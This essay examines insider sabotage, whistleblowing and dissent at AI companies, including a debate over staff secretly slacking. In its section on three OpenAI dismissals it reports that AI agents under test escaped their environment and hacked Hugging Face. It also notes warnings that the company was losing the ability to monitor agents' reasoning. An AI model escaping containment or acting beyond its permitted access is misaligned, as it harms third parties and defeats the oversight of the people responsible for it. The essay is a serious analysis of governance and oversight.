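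A single state-run project could offer isolated sites, government vetting and criminal penalties for leaks, but it would also put the whole effort in one place. If an insider corrupts a model at one of several competing companies, the others still have theirs. In a single project, the same act could set back the country's entire programme, and there would be no competitor with comparable models to check the results.

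Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal checks to make up for missing outside ones, including auditors, a separate team to estimate risks and a board with power to refuse new training runs. Technical staff could also trigger an emergency pause. That would help in a real emergency, but it would also let a saboteur stop the project without damaging anything. One solution would be to let any employee stop a run for a few hours and require a second person to extend the pause.

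### Who would notice a mistake?

Google's secrecy over Dragonfly kept its own privacy reviewers from objecting, and secrecy can hide faults in code in the same way. Suppose that each person who can see a team's code has a 2 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault in a given month. If 100 people can see it, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

If the company restricts the code to ten people, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. An honest mistake would then usually last longer, and so would deliberate damage that looks like one. The company can recover the difference by assigning two independent reviewers from outside the team, provided that each would catch 60 per cent of such faults:

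1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.4² ≈ 87 per cent

Only 12 people can then leak the code, and the chance of finding the fault is as high as before. But the review takes time from people who know enough to find the fault, and the company would probably rather have them on its own projects.

Colleagues can check conclusions about risk as well as code. Anthropic promises to share the full versions of its risk reports with staff who have regular clearance, and expects them to object if the public version leaves out something important. This wide access makes leaks more likely, but it also makes it harder for one person, including an executive, to hide a dangerous test result.

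The right balance depends on what the company most needs to protect. Few people should be able to read a new training method, because its value depends on competitors not knowing it. Corruption is usually a greater danger than leaks for safety test records, so many people should be able to read them but very few should be able to change them. The choice is harder for training code, which contains the secret methods and is also an obvious target for sabotage, so a company has good reason to use both restricted access and outside reviewers.

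## What should happen when workers think the project itself is wrong?

A two-person rule can stop an engineer from corrupting a model alone, but it won't change his belief that the company shouldn't be building the model. He can complain internally, report a danger to the authorities, resign, openly refuse some of the work, or stay and secretly obstruct it. His employer has a strong interest in which he chooses, because managers can answer a complaint or replace someone who resigns, but they may never discover obstruction.

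### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Members can leave (exit) or try to change it (voice). A loyal member puts off leaving and presses for change, and managers take the complaint more seriously if they know the member could still leave.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched, so the railways lost the people who would have complained loudest. Similarly, if the researchers most worried about safety are the first to resign from an AI company, fewer people remain to object to its next decision.

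But workers who stay and object can become easy to ignore. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, and could listen politely and carry on.

In 1983, the management scholar Dan Farrell added neglect as a fourth response, alongside exit, voice and loyalty, to describe workers who stay, say nothing and work badly.

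| Response | Type | What the employer learns | Main risk to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | Voice | The objection, and usually who holds it | A stalled career or dismissal |
| Protected disclosure | Voice, through an authority | Sometimes only that somebody reported it | Retaliation that is hard to prove |
| Resignation | Exit, and voice if the reasons are public | That someone has left, and perhaps why | Lost pay and shares |
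| Open refusal | Voice | The objection and the work it affects | Dismissal |
| Covert obstruction | Neglect, done on purpose | Only that the work is going badly | Dismissal, a lawsuit, a ruined reputation |

Covert obstruction cannot persuade anyone, because managers don't know that there is an objection.

### Does fair treatment reduce harm?

CERT, the Carnegie Mellon programme that helped to study the 49 computer saboteurs, later looked at how employers could make staff less inclined to do harm. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues argued that relying too heavily on monitoring and punishment can make the threat worse. They recommended that employers also make staff feel supported, for example through fair rewards and open communication.

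Their evidence included a survey of organisations concerned with insider threats, which found less misbehaviour where employees seemed to have more support. But the survey was small, and respondents were judging their own organisations, so someone whose employer had just suffered an incident might well have rated its management more harshly. Jerald Greenberg's comparison of workplaces during a pay cut is better evidence of cause and effect, although it concerned theft.

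An experiment to test whether better treatment reduces sabotage would have to be very large. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 does serious deliberate harm each year, and that better treatment halves the rate. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers would expect ten cases a year among those treated as before and five among those treated better, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

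There is more data on complaint channels. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied employees' internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Many complaints can therefore be a sign that staff trust the system. But good management may lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits, and the study did not measure sabotage.

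Good treatment may also do little to satisfy someone whose objection is moral. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work, told Biddle that it had been a "dream company" when she joined. Her objection was to the contracts, so a considerate manager could not have removed it. A fair hearing might still affect what such a person does next. In Skarlicki and Folger's factory survey, workers with unfair pay retaliated less where procedures were good, so people may tolerate a decision they dislike if they think the company made it properly.

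### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report a breach of the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws did not help them, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

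California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some workers who report dangers even if nothing illegal has been done. It covers employees of frontier developers whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

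SB 53 would probably not protect an engineer who builds training software and has no safety duties, though he could still rely on California's general whistleblower law when reporting a suspected crime. SB 53 does not list newspapers, social media or outside safety groups among the recipients of protected reports. A general belief that the race to build powerful AI is reckless may also not be specific enough to qualify for protection.

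The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. It also protects disclosure to the public in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger or the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. But it applies only to suspected breaches of EU law, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The directive therefore doesn't cover objections to a lawful weapons contract.

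The United States has no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. A bipartisan bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, has been before Congress since May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category would include some dangers that are not illegal.

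The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects both parties to be interested in AI safety but considers the timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

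Even a worker protected by law has to show that they were punished because of their report. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued in June over his dismissal, which he says followed his repeated warnings about the safety and bias of the chatbot Grok. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that he now runs a think tank on AI safety.

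SB 53 makes such cases somewhat easier to win. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. None of these laws gives workers a general right to refuse lawful work on moral grounds, which is one of the DeepMind union members' demands.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

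In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR staff and a researcher from another safety group, Redwood Research, spent six days in OpenAI's offices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Their main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

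On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had parted with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and each gives a different account of what the company told them.

Korbak says he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press, a letter the three later published says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

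All three researchers believe OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were pretexts. Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking, and he wrote in a post that he thought these warnings were the real reason (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

OpenAI denies it, and told NPR that each of the three had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Its research leaders later referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said OpenAI was forgiving of good-faith mistakes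 and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Outsiders cannot settle this on the published evidence. OpenAI had tolerated open criticism before the dismissals. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that Korbak wrote in September that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. That makes it less likely that he was dismissed for criticism alone. But three safety researchers lost their jobs together soon after an embarrassing investigation in which two of them had taken part, and OpenAI has not said publicly what they did. It may have good legal reasons to keep personnel matters private. Balesni has invited the company to tell the three directly what its specific concerns are.

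SB 53 might protect Korbak's internal warnings, but it does not list METR as a recipient of protected disclosures. If the researchers sued, OpenAI could argue that it had punished them only for the unprotected conversations.

The letter asks OpenAI to preserve the ability to monitor its models, support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders, and keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company strongly agreed. The letter also asks for clear rules on working with outside groups. These would be a better test of the company's intentions, because staff could check their own conduct against them.

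The researchers worry that their dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Employees who don't know what the researchers did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, so they may avoid permitted ones too. The blogger thezvi, who sides with the researchers, notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that current staff had not commented at all. They may be afraid, but people often say nothing while their employer is in a legal dispute.

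OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which action he was fired for. Korbak complains that he got no such explanation. Giving a specific reason can embarrass the employer if the reason looks trivial, but other workers at least learn what to avoid.

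### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. In a post that drew more than 115 million views, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and gambling with people's lives. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. He still has shares in OpenAI, but his warning also covered that company.

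Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure would eventually cut corners. A whistleblower law would have done little for him, because he had no specific violation to report. He wanted companies to coordinate, and said that even a temporary pause on making models more capable might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

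Quitting gave Coxon a much larger audience than an internal complaint would have. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Coxon may have hastened that call, but he wasn't the only cause. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people, and in July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking for a slower pace.

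Liguori objected to what her employer was already doing. She joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, and began to question her role when she learned of Google's cloud contract with Israel. The day after Google announced its classified Pentagon deal in April 2026, she stopped work, taking a mix of sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October with an internal letter urging colleagues to "stay human".

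Neither resignation is known to have made an employer drop a project. Google did give up Project Maven after employees protested and resigned, but thousands of other employees were also pressing it to do so. A large company loses little work when one person resigns, so the effect depends mostly on what that person says and who listens.

### The case for staying and working badly

After the October dismissals, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, lightheartedly suggested that staff at AI companies slow down, take a long lunch and call their mothers. Earlier in 2026, *OpenAI employees*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, had made a similar proposal in earnest. It appeared just after OpenAI had agreed to military work on terms that Anthropic had refused. Others were telling OpenAI's staff that they had a duty to quit, but the post argued that they need only stop doing good work.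 It said they could overlook faults, check code less carefully and put their energy into office politics.

The argument starts from the claim that OpenAI's leaders are doing serious wrong and misleading people about it. Customers can't stop them by cancelling subscriptions, because the company depends mostly on investors who hope AI will replace employees. But the company needs its staff's work, and staff risk little by slacking, since anyone OpenAI dismisses can easily find another job during an AI boom.

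Several readers rejected the first claim as uncharitable. One pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken out against the government's threat to Anthropic. Others accepted much of the criticism but thought it supported resigning or protesting, which require less justification than deceiving an employer.

The claim that slacking would hold OpenAI back is also doubtful. Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, estimated that 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier-lab employees had signed the July letter. The signatories asked the government to slow AI development and did not endorse slacking. If 9 per cent of a company's researchers did secretly halve their effort, and research is roughly the sum of each person's work, output would fall by 4.5 per cent. A year's progress would then take about 17 days longer, unless some of those researchers controlled a critical stage.

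### Should they quit instead?

Workers can also withdraw their effort honestly, by quitting. Several replies to the post stressed that OpenAI's staff can afford to quit, since they earn a lot and other companies want to hire them.

One commenter answered that someone who stays might later become a whistleblower or gain enough influence to change the company. That is a reason to stay, but not necessarily to work badly. A researcher who does poor work will have less influence over colleagues, and managers can more easily dismiss his warnings as a grudge. Blaming mistakes on people who had left, as the post suggests staff could do, would also harm former colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

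### What secret slacking does to trust

The longest dispute under the post was about promises. A critic argued that every agreement includes an unspoken term that neither side is secretly trying to harm the other, and that someone who breaks it, even for a good cause, gives everyone else he deals with reason to wonder whether he will harm them too. Another commenter thought that turning against an employer after joining in good faith was worse than taking the job intending to do it badly, because nobody could then rely on a record of honest work. He would consider turning against an employer only if the fate of the world were at stake and he were far more confident of that than the post had made him.

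Others had a narrower view of employment. One said he agrees to do certain work for pay, and does not promise to advance whatever the chief executive wants. The post's author added that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed trust first, by founding the company as a charitable project for humanity and then turning it into a business that works for the military. A critic conceded this was a legitimate point, but thought the post should have made it.

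The author compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or to betray the other. A player who always cooperates invites exploitation, so the author thought staff should pay OpenAI back in kind. A critic replied that players make mistakes, and that the other side's errors easily look like betrayal. If both players simply copy the other's last move, one misunderstanding starts an endless exchange of retaliation. If each instead forgives a betrayal one time in three, a mistake leads to only two acts of retaliation on average:

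2/3 + (2/3)² + (2/3)³ + … = 2

This supports some forgiveness when the facts are unclear, but it does not require staff to cooperate forever with a company that keeps breaking its word. Secret slacking also fits the game badly, because retaliation can teach the other player to behave better only if he notices it and knows the reason.

An older LessWrong post, *Snowdenizing UFAI*, treated distrust as an advantage. It appeared after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about mass surveillance in 2013. The post proposed that AI researchers publicly pledge to fight unsafe projects, if necessary by revealing them. Even if nobody leaked anything, fear of leaks would lead managers to vet staff more strictly and require two people to open sensitive files, which would slow the work.

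A reply identified a serious flaw, which is that employers would prefer people who had not signed, so dangerous projects would end up with fewer staff who cared about the danger. Others warned that an exposed government project might speed up and become more secretive, and that leaks would also threaten safer projects. Secretly withholding effort could have the same effect on hiring. If companies begin to suspect anyone concerned about safety of being a likely saboteur, honest critics will lose influence too.

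### Would a rival win?

Some readers accepted that slacking might slow OpenAI but thought this would only help Google DeepMind or xAI overtake it. Whether that would be worse depends on how safely each company would use a lead, and the original post did not compare the companies on this.

Another commenter replied that the leading companies are so far ahead of the rest that weakening any of them would give the world more time. Suppose, for example, that three equally good companies would each take between two and ten years to build AI that matches people at every mental task, with every date in that range equally likely and no company's progress affecting another's. On average, the first would succeed after four years. With two companies, the average would be four years and eight months, and with one, six years.

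Removing one company entirely therefore gains eight months in this example. Secret slacking would gain much less, because OpenAI would still be competing. Resignations might also gain less if the people who left joined OpenAI's competitors. The July letter avoids this problem because it asks the government to slow every company at once, although foreign competitors might not slow down.

### Would safety suffer first?

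Safety researchers may be the employees most likely to object to a company's direction. If 30 per cent of them and 5 per cent of other staff did only half their normal work, safety research would fall by 15 per cent and other work by only 2.5 per cent. The company would reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon but know less about how to control them. One commenter therefore considered deliberately poor work on alignment among the worst things an employee could do.

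An objector who slacks only on work that makes models more capable may still make them less safe, because many tasks affect both capability and safety. A bug that he leaves in the training code might delay a model, or it might carry over into the released version and harm users. Firestone's plant in Decatur kept shipping tyres during its labour dispute, and defects in them harmed drivers.

### Open and secret disobedience

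One reader complained that the critics had apparently never heard of a work-to-rule, in which staff do only what the rules require. Staff who announce one deceive nobody, and their employer can negotiate, hire replacements or accept the delay. Another commenter thought a work-to-rule was probably justified against an evil employer, but objected to dishonest acts such as planting hidden flaws in code.

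Research contracts, however, seldom state how many ideas a researcher must have or how carefully to think about them. To work to rule, researchers would first need to agree on what the job requires, such as fixed hours and a list of assigned tasks. Being open with an employer also doesn't protect customers. Caterpillar knew about its workers' official campaign, but people who bought its bulldozers still got worse machines.

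A worker can also mislead people without lying. A commenter cited a 1944 sabotage manual from the CIA's predecessor, which recommends ways for office workers to slow down an organisation. He guessed that the methods requiring no outright lies should be permissible. But a worker who chooses them because his manager will mistake them for ordinary inefficiency still means to deceive.

Philosophers have a similar debate about disobeying the law. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defined civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law, meant to change a law or policy. In his account, it has to be public because protesters are appealing to other citizens' sense of justice. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that "uncivil" disobedience, including covert acts, can sometimes be justified and may even be a duty. One of her examples is the Americans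 who secretly helped people escape slavery. If they had acted openly, slave-catchers could have found the fugitives.

Her argument shows that secrecy is not always wrong, but it does not automatically justify secret slacking at an AI company. Hiding poor work mainly protects the worker's own job, unlike hiding a fugitive, which protects someone else. The worker could answer that secrecy also makes the slowdown effective, because an employer who knew about it would replace him. He would then have to show that the slowdown does more good than harm, and that resigning or protesting openly would achieve less. Delmas also writes mainly about unjust laws and governments, which people often cannot escape, whereas an engineer who objects to his company can usually resign.
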